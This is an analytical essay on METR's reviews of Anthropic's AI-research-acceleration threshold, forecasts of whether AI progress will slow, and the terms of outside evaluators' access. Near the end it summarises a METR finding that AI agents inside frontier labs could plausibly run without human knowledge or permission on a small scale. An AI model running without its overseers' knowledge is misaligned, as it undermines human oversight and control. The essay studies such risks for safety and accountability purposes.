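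METR's more basic objection was that progress could become dangerously fast before AI fully automated research. Anthropic had tried to show that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate it. But if AI wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results, people could still choose the research direction while everything else went much faster. Anthropic's policy already treated dramatic acceleration as a concern in its own right, so evidence against full automation did not rule out that the threshold had been passed.

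METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's original report. METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option for chances below 1%, as well as earlier indicators such as algorithmic efficiency and research spending.

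METR delivered its review to Anthropic on 27 April, together with an updated version that assumed Anthropic would correct the miscount. The review confirmed that the model it covered was safe in this respect. Almost three weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model, and neither the February report's claims nor METR's review applied to it.

### The August report in public and in private

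Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, mainly assessed Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes Model 2 as apparently more powerful than Mythos. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into its production systems.

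In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The LessWrong post *AI hallucinating misleading information* notes that the report showed capabilities growing faster than linearly, though Anthropic denied that this was double the rate before AI assistance.

The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

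METR's criticism seems fair to me. The public wording was a defensible summary of a central estimate below two, but it left out how close to two the estimate was and how uncertain Anthropic was about it. Under the policy, the threshold is also met if Anthropic *expects* a doubling but has not yet observed one. A company whose progress has almost doubled and is still accelerating might well expect a doubling soon, although the policy does not specify how far ahead the company should look.

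METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, twelve weeks after Anthropic's report. In the interim, the public had only the statement that the factor was below two.

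### System cards and the share offering

Some of Anthropic's system cards also include acceleration figures. Mowshowitz cites an estimate of at least 1.5 from the card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, and about 1.7 from a card for one of the smaller Haiku models.

The public figures rose gradually from 1.5 to METR's 1.9, but the private August report had already put the figure close to two. The estimates may be consistent, since "at least 1.5" allows for 1.97 and the public cards may have relied on fewer unreleased models. Even so, outsiders got lower estimates than Anthropic had, and got them later.

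METR tested several of these models before release, but it did not design its tests to check whether they had passed the threshold. In June it had judged Mythos 5 roughly on trend. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, written answers to questions and an interview with an employee who tracks AI research capabilities. It also ran a few tests over ten working days. In one, the model had to do open-ended research and write a report. Another was a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly.

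METR (2026) asked whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate Anthropic's AI research, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. Both questions resemble the policy's wording, but METR said its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold".

Anthropic's threshold concerns how quickly capabilities are rising, but a test of one model measures only how capable that model is. To estimate the rate of progress, an evaluator needs comparable results for many models over several years, which METR obtained only during its longer assessment. Its September evaluations therefore do not show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

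In the first week of November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, which implies that it did not think it had already done so. Cotra quotes the phrase from Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files with the US regulator before selling shares to the public. An S-1 is supposed to warn investors about risks, so the statement may partly reflect legal caution. But Anthropic had to review METR's report for redactions before METR published it that same week, so it presumably already knew METR's conclusions.

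| Anthropic's statement | METR's finding |
|---|---|
| February: very low risk from automated research | Agreed, but found the evidence inadequate |
| August: faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2" | Plausibly past the threshold on 15 July, with low catastrophic risk |
| September, Opus 5.5 card: at least 1.5 | Did not assess compliance with the threshold |
| Haiku card: about 1.7 | 1.9 on Anthropic's index once it included newer unreleased models |
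| November: "may imminently meet" the threshold | About 2 overall in October, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

### Cotra's argument

Cotra published the case for a crossing on 6 November, the day after METR's reports appeared. The post gives Cotra's personal opinions, not METR's, and relies on the public version of METR's assessment. The argument runs as follows:

1. Anthropic's policy sets the threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, if AI is plausibly the cause.
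2. METR found that capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they had before.
3. METR also found that AI is probably responsible for the large majority of the current acceleration.
4. Anthropic has therefore crossed the threshold.

Cotra says only that it "looks like" Anthropic has crossed the threshold. That conclusion would follow if METR had made the comparison the policy calls for, but METR's comparison was not quite the same.

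### Is the pace high enough?

METR's main estimate from Anthropic's benchmark index is 1.9, slightly below the threshold of two, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Treating the interval as a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale gives roughly a 40% chance that the true ratio is above two. That figure may be too precise because, as Brinsa notes, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR's overall judgement of about two is closer to the threshold, but it relies on evidence that outsiders cannot see.

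The reference period is a bigger problem. Cotra says METR compared progress with the previous twelve months, but METR's reference period was the 19 months from March 2024 to October 2025. The policy also requires a comparison with the fastest extended rate, and METR used an average. The imaginary developer described earlier gained 1 point a month during the reference period and then 1.9. If it had gained 1.2 points a month over its best three generations, the relevant acceleration would be only 1.6 times, and it would need to gain 2.4 points a month to cross the threshold. This difference matters because METR itself was concerned that the reference period was slow for Anthropic.

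The ratio could also be adjusted upward, because the policy's baseline excludes significant help from AI and Anthropic's researchers already used AI models in 2025. If those models had made progress 10% faster during the reference period, removing their effect would raise the ratio from 1.9 to about 2.1. Nobody has published the figures needed to work out which correction is larger.

The policy also does not specify whose progress counts. It refers to the pace of AI progress and to "AI aggregate capabilities" without limiting either to Anthropic's models. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, well short of a doubling. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations for the gap. If the correct one is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, even Anthropic's own acceleration is probably below two. If 1.9 is right for Anthropic, a strict reader could still object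 that the rest of the industry has not sped up as much. METR's finding also covers only well-specified tasks, while "aggregate capabilities" suggests a broader range.

The policy's other comparison is with the rate Anthropic "would expect". Cotra's summary leaves this out. One natural reading is the rate Anthropic would expect today without significant help from AI, and on that reading the threshold is considerably harder to reach. Write *S* for the acceleration over the old rate and *a* for AI's share of the extra speed. Without AI, progress would run at 1 + (1 − *a*)(*S* − 1) times the old rate. For actual progress to be at least twice that,

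$$S \ge \frac{2a}{2a-1} \qquad \text{if } a > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If AI's share of the acceleration is 80%, METR's figure, *S* would have to be about 2.7 to meet the threshold. At METR's central estimate of 2, progress without AI would be 1.2 times the old rate, so progress with AI would be only about 1.7 times as fast as without it (2/1.2), below the required 2. If AI's share were half or less, no acceleration would be large enough.

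Anthropic may not have intended such a strict test. If progress were twice as fast as it would be without AI, the speedup would be attributable to AI by definition, making the separate condition about cause nearly redundant. However, the July revision says that this comparison with a world without AI tools is not sufficient by itself, which suggests that Anthropic wanted both tests. Under a looser reading, "the rate we'd expect" means a continuation of the old trend, which would put METR's estimate close to the threshold.

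### Is AI plausibly the cause?

The condition about cause is easier to satisfy, since it requires only that AI's role be plausible and substantial. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, and Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was making its research significantly faster.

METR's estimate of 80% is weaker support than it appears, because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI's help they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Headcount growth is one of the causes the policy specifically contrasts with automation.

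The policy also contrasts automation with compute, so Tadepalli's argument that growth in research compute brings AI's share below half is relevant to this condition too. A share of, say, 40% could still count as substantial, so the argument does not refute Cotra's premise about cause, but it would refute the claim about pace on the stricter reading.

The policy also requires that the trend would probably bring even greater acceleration if it continued. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis.

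Cotra's conclusion is therefore reasonable given the evidence, but less certain than the post suggests. If the old average rate is the right baseline and only Anthropic's models count, the odds that the company has crossed the threshold are close to even. A crossing is less likely if the baseline is the fastest earlier rate or the rate expected without AI, or if all developers' models count. Anthropic's August claim that it had not reached a factor of two was also overconfident, because its own private estimate could not rule out that it had.

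### Anthropic's reply

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, replied that many of METR's conclusions were ones McCandlish shared. In a post reported by the Associated Press and quoted by Brinsa, McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details.

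The remarks that Brinsa quotes do not address whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. That matters because McCandlish's office is responsible for interpreting the policy, and McCandlish and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, have the final say on whether a risk report's assessment is adequate. Anthropic does not appear to have announced a decision since. Its policy calls for a new risk report every three to six months, so the next is due by mid-February 2027.

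## Whether progress will slow

Anthropic's doubled pace of research matters much more if it lasts. METR's new measurements of public models, published on 20 November 2026, show no slowdown on tasks with checkable answers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also published figures on how AI affects their own research, which are less dramatic than Anthropic's. People who predict a slowdown may mean that AI will go back to improving at its old rate, or only that it will stop accelerating. At a steady doubled pace, AI would still reach any given level of ability in half the time it would take at the old rate.

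### METR's new measurements

By the summer of 2026, METR's suite had too few long tasks to measure the best models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added tasks that take people much longer, as well as more open-ended ones. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours. Horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. METR's original estimate of 212 days (about seven months) per doubling gives a 3.3-fold increase a year. AISI's rate for hacking tasks is between the two, with a doubling every 4.7 months.

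An older result provides a rough check on METR's doubling time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes in March 2025. Reaching 27 hours 20 months later takes 4.8 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. That is close to METR's figure, though the two horizons are not strictly comparable because the old and new tasks differ.

METR also compared the models with skilled people who tried its coding and optimisation tasks. The models usually matched or beat them.

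The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. METR treats the time a person needs for each task as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in these times and recalculated the trend in several ways. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%. For a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 10% change either way gives a range of 3.2 to 4.0 months, or 8- to 13-fold growth a year. The horizons changed much more. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individuals would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

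ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had biased its results by giving its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it had, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for easier tasks, and METR would underestimate both the length of the hardest tasks and the growth in horizons.

The difficulty of a tenfold increase in the horizon also depends on where it starts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This cannot explain the fast growth since early 2025, because the best model had already passed 30 minutes by then. If anything, the older growth rate overstates how much the older models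 improved.

Lewis (2026) objects more generally, in *General capability*, that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does, where each extra degree is the same amount hotter. Time horizons that double every 3.6 months curve sharply upward on a chart of hours but form a straight line on a chart of the logarithm of hours, and nothing about capability itself makes either chart the right one. We can still tell whether growth on a particular scale has slowed. If METR's doubling time went back to seven months, time horizons would be growing more slowly, whatever that meant for capability in general.

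The models did much worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score. A count of useful evaluations might not show such progress, because it stays at zero until a model designs a useful one.

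### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind report

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published two days before METR's update, estimates how often OpenAI's agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the success rates for two task lengths, based on how long OpenAI thinks a person would need. The last row of the table is a rough calculation that fits METR's curve through these two rates, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths.

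| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |

The implied horizon doubled about every five months, slower than METR's 3.6 months but faster than its original estimate of seven. The March figure is the less certain of the two because it is much shorter than any task in the table.

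METR measured a horizon of 27 hours, about 12 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours. Part of the gap may arise because METR times newcomers to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers in the comparison described earlier. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who already knows the code, a two-hour task at OpenAI could be a 10- to 36-hour task on METR's scale, and the two results might agree. This would not explain why OpenAI's horizon appears to be growing more slowly.

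The agents' success also varied greatly with the kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. The trend depends partly on which tasks researchers chose to give the agents. If researchers learned between March and October which tasks suit an agent, the success rate would have risen even without a better model. If they chose harder tasks as the agents improved, the rise understates the improvement.

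Even so, OpenAI's researchers use the agents heavily. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. The highest use was $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that well-known forecasts are badly wrong. Naam compares 80% horizons, which matter more to someone who wants to hand over work without checking it. Some forecasters estimate these horizons from models' scores on ECI, Epoch's capability index. For the same models, their estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, implied horizons more than 100 times as long as either company's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon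 grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

Naam's figures put OpenAI's 80% horizon at about 12 minutes, which roughly agrees with the 16 minutes or so implied by the success rates in the table. But an 80% horizon is very sensitive to tasks that no agent could complete, for instance because the instructions were unclear. If 10% of OpenAI's tasks were like this, an agent would need to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. With the October slope, this would cut the 80% horizon by a factor of almost three, but the 50% horizon by a factor of only 1.4. Naam's conclusion that real research is harder to automate than benchmarks suggest is well supported, but the factor of 33 is much less reliable.

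Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

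A month later the company's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression. In an interview with the Financial Times, published in Arabic as Morris (2026), *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, he said that recursive self-improvement, in which models improve themselves, was a major factor in the company's recent gains. The company had a reputation to repair, because the research firm SemiAnalysis had written in August that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory, according to DeepTech深科技's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026).

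The two accounts can both be true if AI is doing much of the work at Google DeepMind but progress is no faster than before, a situation that Anthropic excluded from its threshold in July. But the October report is better evidence about the pace because, unlike the interview, it included a measured index.

### How much more research labour a faster pace needs

Software would have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the rate of overall progress, according to Cotra's calculation described earlier. That would take four to nine times as much research labour if labour and compute for experiments matter equally.

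Those figures apply only when the faster pace begins. Researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster, so they need more and more labour just to maintain the new pace. Suppose that, before AI helped, research effort had to grow by 50% a year to keep software improving at a steady rate. If software now improves *m* times as fast, and compute for experiments stays on its old trend, then after *t* years AI must have multiplied labour by

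$$U(t) = \left(m \times 1.5^{(m-1)t}\right)^2$$

The term in brackets is the required increase in research effort. It starts at *m* and grows because each year now uses up *m* years' worth of ideas. The square appears because labour has to make up for compute not increasing.

| Speed of software progress | Labour needed at the start | After six months | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the old rate | 4 times | 6 times | 9 times |
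| 2.5 times | 6.25 times | 11 times | 21 times |
| 3 times | 9 times | 20 times | 46 times |

The 50% figure is invented, but the pattern does not depend on it. Cotra's estimate of about ten times as much labour today fits the middle row after six months. The table also shows that keeping progress at double its old pace requires continued gains in productivity. If AI made researchers 6.25 times as productive and then stopped improving their productivity, progress would gradually return to its old rate.

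If Cotra is right, AI has gone from providing little help to providing a tenfold increase in about a year, which is faster growth than the middle row requires. Progress would then keep accelerating, because better models speed up the research that produces the next ones. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year.

A calculation shows how compounding can produce such a short forecast. Suppose AI now progresses at twice its old rate, and the pace doubles again each time AI advances by as much as it used to in a year. The next such advance takes six months, the one after that three months, then six weeks, and the whole infinite series adds up to 12 months. If the pace doubles only after twice as much progress, the total is 24 months. If each advance adds less to the pace than the one before, the total may grow without limit.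 The forecast therefore depends on an assumption about how much each advance speeds up progress, which one year of data from one company cannot test well.

The tenfold figure is open to doubt. Cotra stresses that it means researchers do everything ten times as fast, including thinking and reading, not that each researcher gains nine colleagues. If a researcher spends a fifth of the working day on something AI cannot speed up, such as deciding what to try next, AI can make the researcher at most five times as fast, even if everything else takes no time. A tenfold increase is possible only if no more than a tenth of the old work remains at human speed. This is hard to believe of OpenAI, given its uneven success rates, though Anthropic may be further ahead. Labour may instead have risen less than tenfold, with extra compute for experiments making up the difference, as Tadepalli argues.

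### Chips and reinforcement learning

AI developers cannot keep increasing their computing power faster than the supply of chips grows. Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. A developer can grow faster than the supply for a time by buying a larger share of the chips, but its rivals are trying to do the same.

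Slower growth in chip supply is a weak argument for expecting progress to slow soon. Anthropic's research sped up even though growth in chip supply had already slowed. Epoch also estimates that the capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, because newer chips are much better at this work, though it expects that growth to slow. If chip supply keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, there is little reason to expect it to slow progress. A further fall in the growth rate would matter more, because compute contributes to progress through both larger training runs and experiments.

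Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from whether it succeeded, may have provided a gain that developers cannot repeat. Before 2024, time horizons grew about threefold a year, and by early 2026 they were growing about tenfold a year. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, from early 2026, argued that reinforcement learning caused most of this speed-up. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable fraction of developers' compute.

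The argument for a slowdown rests more on limits to compute than on any weakness in reinforcement learning. A developer that uses 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold in a year with little effect on its total compute budget. A second tenfold increase would require as much compute as the entire original budget. After that, the compute used for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total compute.

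METR's November update is evidence against a slowdown in 2026, because horizons were still growing about tenfold a year, as they had been when the post appeared. The prediction for 2027 is unresolved. AI assistance could also have replaced reinforcement learning as the main cause of fast growth without visibly changing the trend. This would be consistent with METR's finding that the causes at Anthropic changed between late 2025 and October 2026.

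### Whether experiments become the bottleneck

If AI supplied unlimited labour but no additional chips, progress would eventually depend on how many experiments a company could run.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that people have drawn from METR's work at Anthropic. Davidson considers METR's findings strong evidence for the first, that AI will soon fully automate AI research. Davidson finds only moderate support for the second, that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, even without more compute (often called an intelligence explosion).

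Davidson reasons through a feedback loop in which better models provide more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Recent experience suggests that better models add much more labour than Davidson had thought. A shortage of compute would limit how much that labour increases total effort. Progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled without reaching such a limit, which rules out the strongest bottleneck theories but not a limit that takes effect later.

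A formula that economists often use makes this easier to see. Let *L* and *C* be the increases in labour and in compute for experiments, and *R* the resulting increase in research effort:

$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{-\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}C^{-\rho}\right)^{-1/\rho}$$

The number ρ measures how poorly labour can substitute for compute. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes Cotra's assumption, the square root of *L* times *C*. The table shows how research effort responds to labour when compute is fixed (*C* = 1).

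| | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck (Cotra's assumption) | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| Moderate bottleneck (ρ = 0.5) | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| Strong bottleneck (ρ = 1) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Software progress 2.5 times as fast as before would rule out the strong bottleneck, under which no amount of labour could produce that speedup. It would be consistent with the moderate bottleneck, under which the speedup would require about 14 times as much labour, only a little more than Cotra's estimate. But the gap between the moderate bottleneck and Cotra's assumption would be large if AI multiplied labour by 100, because research effort would then increase 3.3-fold under the moderate bottleneck and tenfold under Cotra's assumption.

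If the bottleneck is moderate and compute supplied half of the old progress, the overall pace could never exceed 2.5 times its old rate. It would then fall gradually as ideas became harder to find, unless developers added compute faster than before. A bottleneck can therefore end the acceleration and later return progress to nearly its old pace, and a company would see few signs of it today.

Davidson adds that some algorithms may show their value only in very large training runs. If much future progress depends on such algorithms, AI researchers, however clever, would need larger runs to discover or use them.

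METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, and Mowshowitz lists the absence of strong diminishing returns among METR's main conclusions. Davidson treats METR's finding as some evidence that progress does not depend on large training runs. But Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding, so readers cannot see whether METR examined the kind of moderate bottleneck in the table. The finding also covers only one year. A limit that takes effect once AI has multiplied labour by 100 might arrive after that, or sooner if labour grows as quickly as Cotra suggests.

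### Work that no program can check

Models learn most quickly where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in progress on four measures and found it on three, which are concentrated in programming and mathematics. The exception was WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks that gives models no external tools. Epoch suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on working without tools. It also has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

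Models show a similar weakness in ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores. Faster growth on Anthropic's version of ECI therefore does not necessarily mean that models are improving equally fast at doing a researcher's whole job.

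Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks. They still expect capabilities to keep improving rapidly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they argue that people and organisations will determine how fast AI changes the world. Their position is therefore compatible with METR's measurements, and a short doubling time alone would not refute it.

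Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects full automation to take much longer than Cotra's extrapolation implies. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. That is a substantial probability from someone on the sceptical side, so the disagreement is more about how likely a rapid acceleration is than whether it is possible.

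Weak judgement in models does not have to stop the acceleration. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled while people still supplied much of the judgement. Many decisions in AI research also have a measurable outcome, such as whether a new training method produces a better model. But some of these outcomes take weeks and a lot of compute to obtain, so models get far less practice at choosing research directions than at fixing bugs.

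The gap between checkable and open-ended work matters more for future progress. As AI speeds up everything else, the decisions people still make take up a growing share of the time. If models do not learn to make these decisions, the increase in labour will level off, and progress will stop accelerating even if models keep improving at programming.

### Deliberate delay

Developers could also choose to slow down. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to do so voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed its next model's main training run by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new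 frontier model for capabilities research.

The six-week training delay will probably have little effect. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members wrote *AI 2027*, modelled it in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6% of the delay's length. Such a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so the January run can use whatever its researchers discover. Other companies can also continue as before. A delay would postpone dangerous capabilities for longer if it covered research as well as training, or if several developers agreed to it.

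### What to look for in 2027

METR's and OpenAI's measurements offer the most direct tests of whether progress will slow. The table extends the recent trends by a year and compares them with growth at METR's original doubling time of 212 days and, for OpenAI, at half the recent speed.

| Measurement | If the recent pace continues | If progress slows |
|---|---|---|
| METR's longest time horizon, November 2027 | About 270 hours | About 90 hours |
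| OpenAI's agents on tasks of 2 to 4 hours, October 2027 | About 72% | About 60% |

A horizon of 270 hours is almost seven weeks of full-time work. METR would have to find or build many tasks of that length and estimate how long people need for them. If it cannot, a slowdown or an acceleration could go unnoticed. The OpenAI figures are closer together, and a change in the tasks researchers give agents could hide the difference. Repeating a fixed set of tasks every few months would give more useful results.

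If the doubling time fell well below 3.6 months while chip supply still grew 2.5-fold a year, that would be good evidence for Cotra's compounding. If the doubling time returned to seven months while AI did more and more of the research, that would suggest either a bottleneck or an end to the gains from reinforcement learning. To tell those two explanations apart, outsiders would need to know how developers divide their compute between reinforcement learning, other training and experiments. If AI labour kept growing and progress slowed only at companies short of compute for experiments, a bottleneck would be the better explanation.

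Performance on tasks that require judgement may be the earliest sign of a larger change. METR's staff have yet to see an AI-designed evaluation that they would use, and no model has met Epoch's standard for an employee. The argument from weak transfer will be much less convincing if models pass both tests in 2027, and much more convincing if they fail both while their time horizons grow another tenfold.

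If AI assistance is the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration, the index of a company that uses similar tools, such as Google DeepMind, should also start to rise faster, perhaps some months later. A further year of steady growth in Google DeepMind's index would suggest that something particular to Anthropic mattered more, such as hiring, extra compute or low scores in the earlier period. Anthropic's own results in early 2027 will be harder to interpret, because the delayed training run could look like a slowdown in research.

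## What evaluators may see and publish, and who pays them

Developers keep private some of the data that would best show whether AI progress is slowing, such as how they divide their computing power. Outside evaluators see these data only on terms the developers accept. During 2026 METR gained more freedom to publish what it found, but developers still controlled what it could examine.

### The terms compared

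The table compares METR's main work with developers in 2026 with a deal between Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting company.

| Work | Access | Length | Payment | Confidential material | Developer's control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, May | Best internal models of four companies, raw reasoning, internal information | One-month assessment window | None | Anything a company did not clear for release | Could redact its own information, but not approve the report |
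| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Final model, version with fewer safeguards, raw reasoning | Before release | None | Non-public information, under a non-disclosure agreement | OpenAI reviewed and approved the post |
| METR on Claude Opus 5.5, September | Unreleased model | Before release | None | Non-public information | Anthropic could edit the summary |
| METR's risk-report review, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Short desk review | None | Non-public parts of the report | Anthropic could redact or veto |
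| METR on research acceleration, November | Internal data, interviews, scores for unreleased models | Eleven weeks | None | Any non-public information Anthropic chose | Anthropic could redact, and METR could disclose that it had |
| METR team inside Anthropic, from October | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk staff | Ongoing | None | Predefined categories of sensitive information | Anthropic can redact within those categories, but has no veto |
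| Accenture team inside Anthropic | Newest models and safeguards | Five-year plan | Anthropic pays | No common standard | No common standard |

### Approval, editing and veto

OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. Legally, however, OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

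METR could publish anything that depended only on information that had since become public, so OpenAI had little power to suppress a result that METR could reproduce on the released model. OpenAI had more power over METR's conclusions about the company's safety practices, because those conclusions relied partly on internal incidents that OpenAI had reported privately. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

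Anthropic's right to edit METR's summary of Claude Opus 5.5 is a concern because an edit can soften a finding without leaving any sign, unlike a redaction, which usually leaves a gap that an evaluator can point to.

Anthropic had even more power over METR's October review of the section on misaligned AI in the company's August risk report. According to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it entirely, but did neither. After hearing from Anthropic, METR made minor wording changes and improved a point of method, but kept all its conclusions.

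A veto can mislead the public even if every published review is honest. If evaluators write ten reviews, three of them critical, and companies block two of the critical ones, the public sees eight reviews, only one of them critical. There is no evidence that Anthropic has blocked a METR review, but under a veto the public might never learn of a blocked review.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR had already tried to avoid company approval in the spring. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make such an operation hard to shut down.

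METR wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report from the approved material. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy. It made small corrections and additions in response, but the companies had no right to approve the report.

The companies could, however, leave the project silently at any point before approving the release of their information. If a fifth company had taken part and then left, readers would not have known. The report might therefore describe only companies that were comfortable with what METR had found.

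Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so it did not note the removal of some interesting supporting details. METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement. It objected to relatively few redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to the assessment.

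Leaving out weakly supported claims is good practice in any report. Avoiding comparisons is a more serious limitation, because readers cannot find out which company monitors its agents best. METR stands by its conclusions and called the pilot an improvement on earlier arrangements, but said the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

### What changed in October

METR published its principles for risk assessment on 14 October. METR explains in its November assessment that, under its approach to transparency, it may disclose whether a company used its right to redact and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. In the spring, METR had disclosed only the redactions it considered highly relevant.

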